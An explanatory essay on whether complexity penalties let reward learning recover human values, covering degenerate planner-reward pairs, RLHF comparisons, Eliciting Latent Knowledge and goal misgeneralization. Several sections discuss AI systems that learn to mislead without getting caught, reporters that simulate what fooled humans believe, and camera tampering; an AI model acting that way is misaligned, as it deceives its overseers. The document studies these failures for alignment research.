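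Proposition 8 concerns planner-reward pairs that look sensible. The planner −p does with a reward R what p would do with −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so negating both the planner and the reward in a compatible pair gives another compatible pair. The same procedure converts each pair into the other, so their complexities differ by at most c. If a good account of Dana is that she likes coffee and pursues her wishes imperfectly, there is an account of almost the same length in which she dislikes coffee just as much and systematically pursues the opposite of what she wants.

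Two accounts of almost the same length can still differ greatly in plausibility. Under Solomonoff's prior, a difference of 10 bits makes the shorter account about a thousand times more plausible than the longer one. But no observation of Dana can change those odds, and which account is shorter depends on details of the language used to write them.

### What remains a conjecture

These propositions do not prove that simplicity selects a wrong pair. The shortest program for Dana's behaviour might represent what she really wants and then compute her flawed plans. The sensible pair would then be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs, which are built from π, would be slightly longer. To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann need their Conjecture 9, which states that the pair we would endorse is not close to the minimum complexity. They support it with mostly qualitative arguments, because formally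 defining that pair would already come close to solving the problem.

One of their reasons is that such a pair contains a lot of information about bias. In experiments on anchoring, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person has to specify how strong this effect is for chocolate, for wine, and so on. However, π already records what Dana would pay for chocolate after seeing any number, so those figures do not make the account longer than π. What is missing from π is which price reflects the chocolate's value to her and which is the mistake.

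Their better reason is that such judgements depend on who makes them. American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People disagree about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles where common choices violate standard decision theory, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions also alters how people assess their own values. Choosing a particular pair therefore adds information that is not in π. If a million acceptable pairs were equally long, naming one would take about 20 bits. This argument is weaker if the designers would accept any of these pairs, because then only the shortest has to be close to the minimum.

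Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that thinkers have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for separating wishes from errors. They call this indicative but not a proof. In the version they submitted to NIPS, a formal theorem rested on the assumption that a person's biases are complex even given their policy. The reviewer objected that the paper did not justify this strong assumption, but later found the authors' explanation convincing.

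The conjecture is plausible but unproved. If it is false, simplicity might select the right pair, but by Proposition 8 that pair would still be at most c bits simpler than its exact opposite.

### Ordinary regularisers

The result might not matter in practice, because nobody trains a reward model by minimising Kolmogorov complexity. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised this point in an introductory note to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a blog post that gives an informal version of the proof. Shah wrote that the proof does not clearly extend to arbitrary regularisation techniques, but took it as a sign that they would fail too.

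Proposition 8 does carry over to weight decay. Suppose one neural network represents the reward and another the planner. Flipping the sign of every parameter in the reward network's linear output layer negates the reward. If the planner's weights on its reward input also change sign, the planner behaves as before. Weight decay penalises the squares of the parameters, which haven't changed. The two solutions therefore fit equally well and receive the same penalty, so c is zero here.

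In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) simulated twelve kinds of people moving around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried a positive or negative reward. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or noisy. A neural network with a small weight penalty learned the planner from 8,000 demonstrations, while the algorithm inferred the rewards.

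In one version, the planner network first learned to imitate a perfectly rational agent and was then trained jointly with the rewards. Acting on the inferred rewards earned 86.4% of the maximum on average. Joint training without the imitation step earned 2.6% for every one of the twelve kinds of people, which suggests that the inferred rewards reflected nothing about the person.

Yet the version without the head start predicted behaviour better. For the perfectly rational person, it predicted 72.4% of moves correctly on new maps, compared with 63.6% for the version with the head start. A developer who chose between them by predictive accuracy would have picked the one with useless rewards. The experiment used simulated people, small networks and a single weak penalty, so a different regulariser might have done better. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement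 Learning* (2024) extends its theoretical analysis to include assumptions about the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to favour some solutions over others, and finds the results largely unchanged. That bias therefore seems unlikely to resolve the ambiguity.

### Penalties on computation time

The degenerate pairs seem to repeat computation unnecessarily. To choose between coffee, tea and water, the greedy planner computes the reward of each, running π again each time. A complexity measure that counts running time as well as program length might therefore exclude these pairs.

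Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures, one that adds the running time to the program length and one that adds its logarithm. Neither affects the indifferent planner, which runs π once and stops. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs also remain simple if the planner can read the reward function's source code, because it can then detect that the code is a wrapper around π and run π directly. The paper only sketches this proof, and a critic could still suppose that the sensible pair is the quickest short way to compute a person's behaviour, which would be another way of denying Conjecture 9.

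Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward would not exclude all three pairs. The indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward, and the other two have very simple planners. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would still allow mixtures, such as a pair in which the person is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

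### Does the argument undermine Occam's razor everywhere?

Critics have objected that the same reasoning would discredit simplicity in physics. If L is the laws of nature, C the initial conditions and E the whole history of the universe, then L(C) = E. There are degenerate pairs here too. The initial conditions could be empty and the laws a list of everything that happens, or the initial conditions could contain the entire history and the laws do nothing. Physicists do not usually worry about these pairs, and they use simplicity to choose between theories.

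Physicists mostly use simplicity to predict events they haven't yet observed, and rival theories tend to predict different results for some future experiment. Simplicity may work just as well for predicting what Dana will do. But Armstrong and Mindermann start from complete knowledge of what she would do, and all compatible pairs predict the same behaviour. The pairs differ in what they imply a helper should do for her, and observing more of her behaviour would give no evidence about which implication is right.

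Formal defences of Occam's razor have the same limit. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a recent defence from statistical learning theory that does not assume the best hypothesis is simple, but calls the razor's wider relevance to decision making "obscure". *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) makes a similar complaint about policy choice. The Occam bound is also a guarantee about prediction, so it cannot help us choose between explanations that predict the same choices.

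The objection is stronger for questions in physics that no experiment could test, such as what would have happened under different initial conditions. Someone who trusts simplicity there should explain why it fails for human wishes. A possible answer is that physical laws do operate on initial conditions, whereas a brain may not contain separate parts for a planner and a reward. If so, no pair of planner and reward is the true one, and the choice depends on which parts of a person's behaviour we think a helper should respect.

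### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward, which nobody could deduce from observing behaviour. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

Even the very weak assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want excludes the anti-greedy pair, in which Dana always gets the least she can, and the indifferent pair, in which there is nothing for her to get. It does not exclude the greedy pair, in which she succeeds perfectly at everything. To exclude that pair, we also have to assume that people sometimes make mistakes, and say which actions are mistakes.

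Armstrong and a reader of his post disagreed about how far this process must go. The reader argued that a few everyday facts, such as that a person holding a knife made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, already rule out large groups of harmful rewards. Armstrong replied that many wrong rewards simpler than the right one would remain, and that supplying enough information to exclude them all amounts to writing the right reward by hand. Neither measured how many harmful rewards a given set of constraints leaves.

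Shah and colleagues' experiment shows that a strong assumption about how people plan works best when it is true but can fail badly when it is false. Their successful version learned a model of the planner, starting from the assumption that people are close to rational. An exact model of a perfectly rational planner did even better when the person was perfectly rational, earning 98.1% of the maximum. For a person who chose noisily, the exact model earned 8.7%, while the learned model earned 91.3%.

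They also tried assuming that the person's reward is known for some tasks. The network learned how people plan from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000, which earned 89.5% on average. Economists use a similar approach. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour alone cannot identify both a person's rewards and their beliefs, but that knowing the reward makes the beliefs easier to recover. For a player serving in a game, for instance, a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss is reasonable.

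Other proposals change the assumption about rationality. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, assume only that a person improves with practice. They prove guarantees for some ways of inferring preferences under this assumption, and show that none is possible in other cases. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests assuming that people make good use of limited time and attention, and argues that this assumption, unlike a simplicity prior, may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Armstrong and Mindermann were sceptical of that approach because they thought it would be extremely difficult to apply and that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

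They suggest looking inside the person instead. In their example, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is betting as if his hand is even stronger. She might want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she might want to flatter Bob and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. The computation behind her call differs between the two cases, so someone who could read it might be able to tell which reward she has. This only works if we know what the parts of the computation represent, and working that out for a human brain is itself a hard problem.

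### What a comparison assumes about the judge

Asking people to compare answers might seem to avoid all this, since it replaces inference from behaviour with a direct question. But picking answer a over answer b is also an action, and a planner of some kind connects it to what the annotator wants. The Bradley-Terry formula specifies that planner. With a parameter β for how reliably the judge picks the answer with the higher reward, it reads

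P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(β × (r(a) − r(b)))

Replacing β with −β and r with −r leaves every probability unchanged. This is a simple case of Proposition 8, in which the judge reliably picks the answer that is worse under the opposite reward. Developers exclude this case by making the very reasonable normative assumption that β is positive, and they usually set it to 1.

A single value of β also implies that the judge errs only at random, and more often when the rewards are close. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes changing β for comparisons where a cognitive bias is likely, so that the reward model learns less from them, but someone still has to identify those comparisons.

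The formula also assumes that a stable preference exists, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the usual approach treats disagreement among raters as noise around that preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found identical content whose ratings spanned the entire scale. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between pieces of text, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Some of those people may have forgotten unfamiliar text, so the result doesn't show that their original choices were arbitrary, but it does make it harder to treat each choice as evidence of a stable preference.

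Even when preferences are stable, the formula cannot be used to tell a systematic error from a preference. Suppose annotators compare equally accurate answers and pick the one that is 100 words longer 73% of the time. A reward that gives 1 point per 100 words predicts this exactly. A reward that ignores length predicts it too, if the annotators' perception of quality rises by 1 point per 100 words. Both accounts use the same formula with the same numbers, so they have the same description length, apart from a label, and assign the same probability to any set of comparisons. But a policy should write longer answers only if the first account is correct.

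A developer could separate what people want from how they err by adding pairs of answers with known rewards, as Shah and colleagues did with their simulated people. For example, the developer could add 100 words of padding to an answer and stipulate that the padding is worth nothing. Any preference for the padded version would then count as error, which the developer could estimate and subtract from other comparisons. The stipulation is a normative assumption about the reward. Subtracting the error also assumes that length misleads the judge by the same amount when the extra words carry real information.

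## Whether the intended goal is simpler than its look-alikes

A complexity penalty cannot separate two explanations of almost equal length, such as the degenerate planner-reward pairs and the pair they come from. Many of the goals a network might learn from feedback differ more in complexity than these do. If the goal the designers intend is clearly simpler than the others that fit the feedback, regularisation could find it without further human judgements.

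The argument for expecting this has four steps:

- The intended goal fits the feedback nearly as well as any rival does.
- The intended goal is simpler than the rivals that fit better.
- Training with a penalty on complexity finds the simpler goal.
- Therefore, training with such a penalty yields the intended goal.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth gave a version of this argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He relies on noisy feedback instead of an explicit penalty, which has a similar effect because the noise stops training from fitting the finest details of the data. He worries that training will instead produce a model of the data-collection process. Any way of collecting feedback only approximates what people value. For example, annotators overlook mistakes, so a system that modelled the annotators, including their oversights, would predict their feedback better than one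 that modelled their values.

Wentworth expects the values to be simpler because of pretraining. Many neural networks represent the concept "tree" very simply, by the activity of one or a few neurons, without being trained to. He explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises whatever about an object matters far away from it. The position of each molecule in a tree has no noticeable effect at a distance, so a network can predict well without it. He gives about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction also end up with a simple representation of human values. Fine-tuning on feedback would then only have to point to that representation, which would serve as the word for "correct" that rule B needed.

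Even if the representation exists, Wentworth gives a 10–20% chance that training will use it. He puts the chance of the whole path working in the short term at about 10%. The main failure he expects is a system that only appears to do what people want, because people kept the versions that appeared to do so.

The reasoning about natural abstractions also has a gap. A network that predicts human text well probably also represents what people say about values, perhaps with a separate concept for each group of people. Feedback consists of what people say, so these concepts would fit it better than the values themselves. If these concepts are just as easy to point to, the intended goal has no advantage in simplicity, however simply the network represents it.

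### How much feedback is too much

Wentworth's argument requires feedback good enough to show that human values are relevant, but too poor to reveal how the data-collection process departs from them. He concedes that there may be no data that satisfies both conditions. The two-part code can show what these conditions involve.

Suppose annotators approve or reject single answers, 10% of which are misleading. They catch and reject nine in ten of the misleading answers and approve everything else. The rule "reject misleading answers" then mispredicts 1% of the judgements, "reject answers that annotators will catch as misleading" mispredicts none, and "approve everything" mispredicts 9%. Suppose also that "approve everything" takes no bits to state, "reject misleading answers" takes 40, and the rule about getting caught takes 540, because it has to describe what annotators notice.

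The honest rule gives a shorter total description than approving everything after a little over 100 answers. The rule about getting caught takes 500 more bits to state than the honest rule but saves about 0.08 bits per judgement, so its total description becomes shorter after about 6,200 answers. A penalty on complexity therefore selects the intended goal between roughly 100 and 6,200 answers. With less feedback it selects approving everything, which is too crude, and with more it selects the rule about getting caught, which is a model of the annotators.

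If every judgement also had a 20% chance of being a random slip, both limits would move, and the honest rule would win with between about 480 and 42,000 answers. Random slips make it harder to detect the pattern in what annotators miss.

In this example, more feedback eventually makes the reward model worse, which is unusual for a statistical method. Annotators systematically miss misleading answers, so their additional judgements add evidence for the wrong rule. A developer could in principle stop collecting data before the model gets worse, but finding that point would require knowing the length of both rules and how often annotators miss misleading answers.

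The example also assumes that the intended goal is much simpler, which is the step of the argument that most needs support. If the two rules were the same length, the rule about getting caught would win as soon as annotators missed a single misleading answer.

### Not misleading people and not getting caught

The difference in length may not be large. "Don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require a model of what the other person believes, which is probably the most complex part of either rule. The second rule has an extra clause in English, but a network might still learn it more easily because getting caught has visible effects. Annotators get annoyed and reject an answer when they notice that it has misled them, but if they don't notice, their feedback looks the same as it does for an honest answer.

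If training reaches the second rule first, early stopping can't help. The usual argument for early stopping is that the first updates capture a simple pattern that generalises well, and later ones capture noise. Here the first updates would already favour the wrong rule, and later ones would not correct it, since the feedback contains no evidence against it. Some proposals therefore block particular updates to a system's goals instead of stopping all updates at a certain time.

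This objection rests on an example, and a network pretrained on a lot of text may already have a simple representation of deception. But it does show that anyone relying on regularisation needs evidence about the specific competing goals, because a general tendency towards simple functions doesn't determine which of these two is simpler. It also shows that "simpler" has to mean whatever the particular method favours. Early stopping favours what the network learns first, and weight decay favours what it can represent with small parameters, which is not necessarily the rule that takes the fewest words to state in either case.

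### A translator and a simulator of human judgement

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) make a more detailed comparison of this kind in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people, but some of those actions may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

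To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second output, called a reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Developers would train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to answer confidently, then use it on cases that people cannot judge.

Two reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, would do equally well in training. Christiano and colleagues describe them by supposing that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The direct translator works out the correct value of each human concept from the predictor's variables. For instance, if the predictor has a variable for what is at each position in space, the translator can find the diamond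 by looping over the positions. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person who saw them would believe. Their answers differ when a plan fools people, which is when the developers most need the reporter.

If the labellers ever make a mistake, the human simulator fits the data better than the intended reporter does, because it copies the mistake. It is therefore another example of Wentworth's rival, a model of the process that produced the data. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels. The intended reporter then fits as well as anything can, which is the first step of the argument for regularisation, and the outcome depends only on which reporter the penalty favours.

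The translator looks simpler at first because it needs only a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables. The simulator needs the concepts, all the relationships among them and a procedure for drawing conclusions from them. Training a separate reporter for each question would increase the difference. A translator that only answers questions about diamonds needs to define very few concepts, while a simulator may still need most of the human model to work out what a person would think.

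However, the translator's length can grow with the predictor, while the simulator's length depends on the human's Bayes net, not the predictor's. Christiano and colleagues imagine predictors that represent the world in terms of rigid bodies, then molecules, then atoms, then fields. Each change puts another layer between the predictor's variables and a question such as how many people are in a room. To use invented numbers, if the simulator takes a million bits and each layer adds 300,000 bits to the translator, the translator is shorter with three layers (900,000 bits) but longer with four (1.2 million). Christiano and colleagues argue that essentially any penalty on complexity, including weight decay and early stopping, will face the same problem.

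Christiano and colleagues grant that the physics example is unrealistic and that it cannot continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. Another reply is that the human simulator should become more complex too. A developer with a more capable predictor could also have better AI assistants, which would teach the human labellers more, and the simulator would then have to imitate better-informed people. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the labellers' knowledge would keep pace with the predictor's. Training a large network may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than anything that resembles science, so a predictor could represent facts that nobody has the resources to explain to the labellers.

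The intended reporter might well be simpler than its look-alikes when the predictor is small and more complex than them when the predictor is large. If so, an experiment on today's systems could support using a complexity penalty but be a poor guide to how well it would work on a later system.

### Penalties on computation

A penalty on running time seems to favour the translator, because the simulator has to run inference in the human's Bayes net to answer even one question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor is very large, with 10 trillion variables for example, looking up an answer may involve reading a great many of them.

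Unlike a penalty on length, a penalty on computation time might continue to work as predictors grow. Exact reasoning in a realistic Bayes net is infeasible, so a simulator designed to be as accurate as possible can always use more time to improve its answers. The translator can reuse the predictor's reasoning, and a larger predictor has done more of it. Christiano and colleagues consider this idea more promising than their earlier ones.

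Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is that the training questions may not be hard enough. If a simulator can answer all of them perfectly with a fixed amount of work, a sufficiently large predictor will make the translator slower than the simulator. Adding extremely hard questions doesn't necessarily help, because the simulator and the translator might both fail them. Neither could read an encrypted message without the key, for example. The developers would need questions that the simulator answers slowly and the translator answers quickly, and they would have to make sure that no shortcut speeds the simulator up. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether someone could construct such a data set.

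"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising a reporter for all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads. The simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, while the translator can read the variables for the diamond itself, which the predictor computes earlier. If a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen and the screen later tears, the translator can answer once the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether anybody will notice.

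But a reporter could take a quicker route than translation or full simulation by saying "yes" as soon as it can establish that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe it is. Suppose a competent robber first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. After the tampering, the predictor may not yet have worked out whether the theft will happen, but it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe. The reporter then answers "yes", and it may be wrong. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty favours it over honest translation.

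Another penalty would target inconsistencies between a reporter's answers across many situations. Suppose two situations differ only slightly, and the tampering is obvious to people in one but not in the other. A human simulator would report it only in the first, which might reveal how the simulator works. Christiano and colleagues reply that some other false story would probably pass any checks that people can apply, although they call their argument far from watertight. They think some consistency check might give honest translation a large computational advantage.

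Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find one plausible situation in which it would fail, which is a sensible standard for anyone who wants a guarantee. Their counterexamples therefore refute the claim that the intended reporter is always simpler or faster, but they provide little evidence about how often it is. At the time, Christiano put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

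### Rewarding a reporter for depending on the predictor

A translator works with only one predictor, because its answers would be gibberish if the predictor's variables had different meanings. A human simulator needs little more than the video, so it would work with many different predictors. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalising a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

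A simulator could evade this penalty by storing a description of the intended predictor and giving nonsense answers when connected to any other. This adds few bits if the predictor is simple to describe. A predictor can be simple to describe and still be huge, as when it applies a few physical laws to an enormous number of atoms, so the same predictor could defeat both this penalty and the penalty on the translator's length.

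In practice, the method would estimate how specific a reporter is from the size of the smallest predictor that works with it. An even simpler trick is therefore for a simulator to check only the predictor's total size and answer nonsensically if the predictor is too small. The simulator then gets full credit for specificity while adding almost no complexity.

A later proposal, the circuit distillation prior, tries to repair this. It measures the size of a function by the number of logic gates in a circuit that computes it, which limits running time as well as length. It then scores a reporter by

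size of the reporter + information needed to specify the predictor, given that the reporter works with it

The trick of checking the total size no longer helps, because knowing that a predictor has a million gates still leaves a vast number of possible predictors. The second term therefore stays about as large as before. Apart from such tricks, the second term is roughly the size of the real predictor minus the size of the smallest predictor that works with the reporter.

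Suppose a predictor has 100 million gates, 20 million of which model people. The human simulator needs only those 20 million, since it can use the predictor's model of people to work out what they would believe. If the simulator has 60 million gates, its score is 60 + (100 − 20), or 140 million. The translator needs the whole predictor, so its second term is zero and its score is simply its own size. A translator of 130 million gates would therefore have the better score, although it is more than twice the size of the simulator and would have a worse one without the second term.

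Storing a copy of the predictor doesn't help the simulator either, because each gate the simulator checks adds at least one gate to the reporter and removes only one from the second term. A more efficient check might exist, and it would reduce the translator's advantage to the size of that check.

The proposal relies on a weaker claim about simplicity, but that claim could still be false. In the same example, the method would reject a translator of 200 million gates. The translator's advantage can't exceed the size of the predictor, so the method fails whenever translation is much more complex than the predictor. The proposal also gives no training procedure, and finding the smallest predictor that works with a given reporter is likely to be very hard.

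The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss the related idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state or are hard to predict. A human simulator can also earn this reward by treating the internal state as a random number, using it to pick one of the possible worlds consistent with the video, and describing that world. Its answers then vary with the predictor's state without translating any of it.

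### Which goal did the CoinRun agent learn?

All of these arguments concern idealised learners. When several goals fit the training data, experiments on trained policies can show which one the network learned, but usually not why.

In the best-known experiment, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels of CoinRun, with the coin in its usual place at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. When tested on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

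The reward in this experiment was correct, and getting the coin and moving right earned the same reward in training. The first step of the argument for regularisation therefore held, but training still produced the wrong goal. Either moving right is simpler for the network than getting the coin, or training doesn't select the simplest goal.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so its score needs to be compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of random-coin levels. A policy that always moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.5%. They suggest that the trained agent's small advantage comes from avoiding monsters and lava. In some levels, the trained agent had the coin in view behind it but kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

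A few informative levels changed the result. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place in 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in testing, and moving it in more levels helped further. A separate paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), reports a similar effect in an agent that trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level and learned to find coins anywhere in it.

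The two-part code shows why so few levels could matter. Two per cent of 100,000 levels is 2,000. If going right misses the coin in about 45% of those, as it did for Armstrong and colleagues' simple policy, the rule "go right" makes about 890 errors, which take some 7,300 bits to correct. "Get the coin" could therefore be thousands of bits longer than "go right" and still give the shorter total description. The code can favour the intended goal even if that goal is not the simpler one, provided the data contain enough cases where the two conflict. However, reinforcement learning does not minimise this code, so the calculation shows only that a preference for short descriptions would predict the result.

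Other explanations also predict it. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn goals that are easier than the intended one, but a goal can be easier because it uses simpler features or because it gives more frequent signals of progress. In another of their games, an agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. They trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with the ratio reversed. In the tests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, even though half were useless. Collecting keys may not be simpler than opening chests, but during training the agent had to collect keys first, and doing so reliably led to reward.

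In a further experiment, the agent had to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. In testing, it could choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line was in the way. "Go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" are about equally long in English, so the length of the English description does not explain why the network preferred colour to shape.

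Even within one CoinRun agent, different parts learned different goals. The actor chose actions, and the critic estimated how much reward would follow. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the end wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, the actor moved straight through and kept going right, away from the positions the critic valued most. The two parts shared most of their network and learned from the same levels. A developer measuring how simple the agent's goal is would therefore have to specify whether they meant the actor's goal or the critic's.

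Armstrong and colleagues state that an AI system selects the simplest goal compatible with its data, but their experiment did not measure the complexity of either goal. Their remedy did not depend on simplicity. They let an agent explore 50 of the new levels without reward, then used a proprietary algorithm to construct two goals that both fit the training data. An agent trained on the average of the two got the coin in 65.4% of levels. The figure rose to 71.7% when a person indicated which goal was right by choosing between two images. That choice conveys one bit of information, and it helped only because the algorithm had already found the intended goal and one rival. Independent replication would be valuable because the researchers are promoting a product.

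These experiments varied the levels but not the strength of a complexity penalty, so they cannot show whether a stronger penalty would have helped or hurt. If moving right is the simpler goal, a stronger penalty should make the agent more likely to learn it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models provide a different test. When developers fine-tune a model (train it further) on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour, it can start to behave badly on unrelated questions too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The fine-tuning examples are consistent with either a change confined to the narrow task or a general change in the model's behaviour.

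Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, tried to get the narrow change instead by varying the learning schedule for a fine-tuning data set. They found no strong run that fit the examples at least as well and was also better aligned on the broader questions. This counts against the idea that the narrow solution is nearby and training merely happens to miss it. But they tested only one data set and one kind of variation, and a penalty designed to keep the change narrow might work better.

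The broad change was also uneven, with much worse answers to some questions than to others. Zhang and colleagues could partly predict this unevenness from the model's internal activity on each question before the narrow fine-tuning. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the model's activity on the training examples and on the broader questions in similar ways, with moderate to high similarity between the two shifts.

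One possible explanation is that a general change is simpler for the network, because only a confined change needs a test for whether the current question belongs to the narrow task. The similar shifts in activity fit this explanation, but they would also fit if training strengthens a tendency the model already has, regardless of how many bits it would take to describe. Neither the similarity of the shifts nor the success of the prediction measures complexity.

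The prediction from earlier activity suggests that previous training affects which solution the network finds. If so, a developer cannot judge from the goals and the feedback alone whether the intended goal is simpler than its rivals. The same examples could produce a narrow change in one model and a broad change in another.

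## Measuring the complexity of a neural network

None of the experiments on CoinRun or on narrow fine-tuning measured how complex the competing goals were, partly because the obvious measure, counting the bits in the raw weights, is useless for neural networks. A reward model with seven billion 16-bit weights takes 112 billion bits to send. If its training data are 60,000 comparisons, a developer can list the human choices without any model in 60,000 bits, one per choice. A two-part code that starts with the raw weights is almost two million times longer than that list, even if the network predicts every choice correctly.

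A network with seven billion weights would still take up seven billion bits if each weight were rounded to a single bit. Yet reward models predict new human choices better than chance, so they must have captured some regularity, which should make the data shorter to describe. File size is therefore a poor measure of what a network has learned from the comparisons.

### Parameter counts

Classical statistics often measures a model's complexity by the number of its adjustable parameters. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) describe a 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues that challenges this measure. Ordinary image-classification networks reached 100% accuracy on training images with random labels. Because random labels contain nothing to learn, a network that fits them can only guess on new images, but networks of the same kind predict well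 when trained on real labels. The parameter count is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. Refined MDL has the same problem, because its penalty depends on what a network could fit, not on what it has learned.

Test error does not rise steadily with the number of parameters either. It can rise as a model approaches the size at which it just fits the training data perfectly, then fall again as the model grows further, a pattern known as double descent. The pattern already appears in least-squares regression. Suppose there are n data points, p parameters, independent Gaussian inputs and noise of variance 1, and the method picks the smallest coefficients whenever several solutions fit perfectly. The average test error due to fitting noise is then p/(n − p − 1) when p is below n − 1, and n/(p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1. For 100 data points:

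| Parameters | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error due to noise | 1.0 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

With 100 parameters, only one solution passes through every point, and it usually has huge coefficients, whereas with 1,000 parameters many solutions do, including one with small coefficients. The total error also includes any part of the true pattern that the model misses, which depends on the problem. But a developer who stopped adding parameters when the test error began to rise would not see it fall again.

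### Weight size and flatness

In that regression, the size of the coefficients mattered more than their number, which suggests measuring a network's complexity by the sum of its squared weights, which weight decay penalises. Another possible measure is flatness, or how far the weights can move before the loss rises noticeably. In the 1990s, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber justified a preference for flat solutions by their shorter description length. If the weights can move a long way without raising the loss much, fewer digits are enough to specify them.

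The sum of squared weights and the sharpness of the loss can both change while the network computes exactly the same function. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by u, replaces any negative result with zero, and multiplies by v. With u = 1 and v = 1, the sum of squares is 2. With u = 10 and v = 0.1, every output is the same as before, but the sum is 100.01. For an input of 1 and a target of 1, the squared error is (uv − 1)², and its curvature in the steepest direction is 2(u² + v²), which is 4 for the first pair of weights and about 200 for the second. The second network is therefore much sharper than the first, although both generalise equally well because they compute the same function.

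Weight decay avoids part of this problem, because training with it favours the balanced version, u = v = 1. But its penalty, the sum of squared weights, ignores how many digits a weight needs. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) write each weight as a fraction and encode its sign, numerator and denominator. In their code, 1/10 takes 13 bits and 1,117/50,000 (0.02234) takes 57, yet weight decay penalises 1/10 about twenty times more heavily because it is larger. In principle, the digits of one tiny weight could hold an entire data set at almost no penalty, though Lan and colleagues concede that gradient training would most probably never find such a weight.

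### Predicting each label before training on it

Developers can shrink a network's file by deleting or rounding weights. The prequential code, which builds on A. P. Dawid's work in 1984, transmits the human choices without sending the weights. The sender and receiver both have the pairs of answers, and they agree on an architecture, starting weights and a training procedure, including its random seed. The sender encodes the first block of choices with no model, at one bit each. Both then train the same network on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until all the choices have been sent.

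A choice takes −log₂ P bits, where P is the probability that the network gave it beforehand. If P was 0.9, the choice takes 0.15 bits, and if P was 0.1 it takes 3.3. An invented reward model might do as follows:

| Comparisons | Average bits per choice | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 1.000 | 1,000 |
| Next 9,000 | 0.800 | 7,200 |
| Last 50,000 | 0.676 | 33,800 |
| All 60,000 | 0.700 | 42,000 |

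This is 18,000 bits shorter than the plain list. The receiver ends up with both the choices and the 112-billion-bit trained network, because anyone who knows the procedure can regenerate the weights from the data.

Blier and Ollivier compared several codes on two standard image data sets, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs). The receiver already has the images and needs only the labels. For the codes that send weights explicitly, they took network sizes from other researchers' results and left out the bits needed to encode the labels, so the true totals would be higher.

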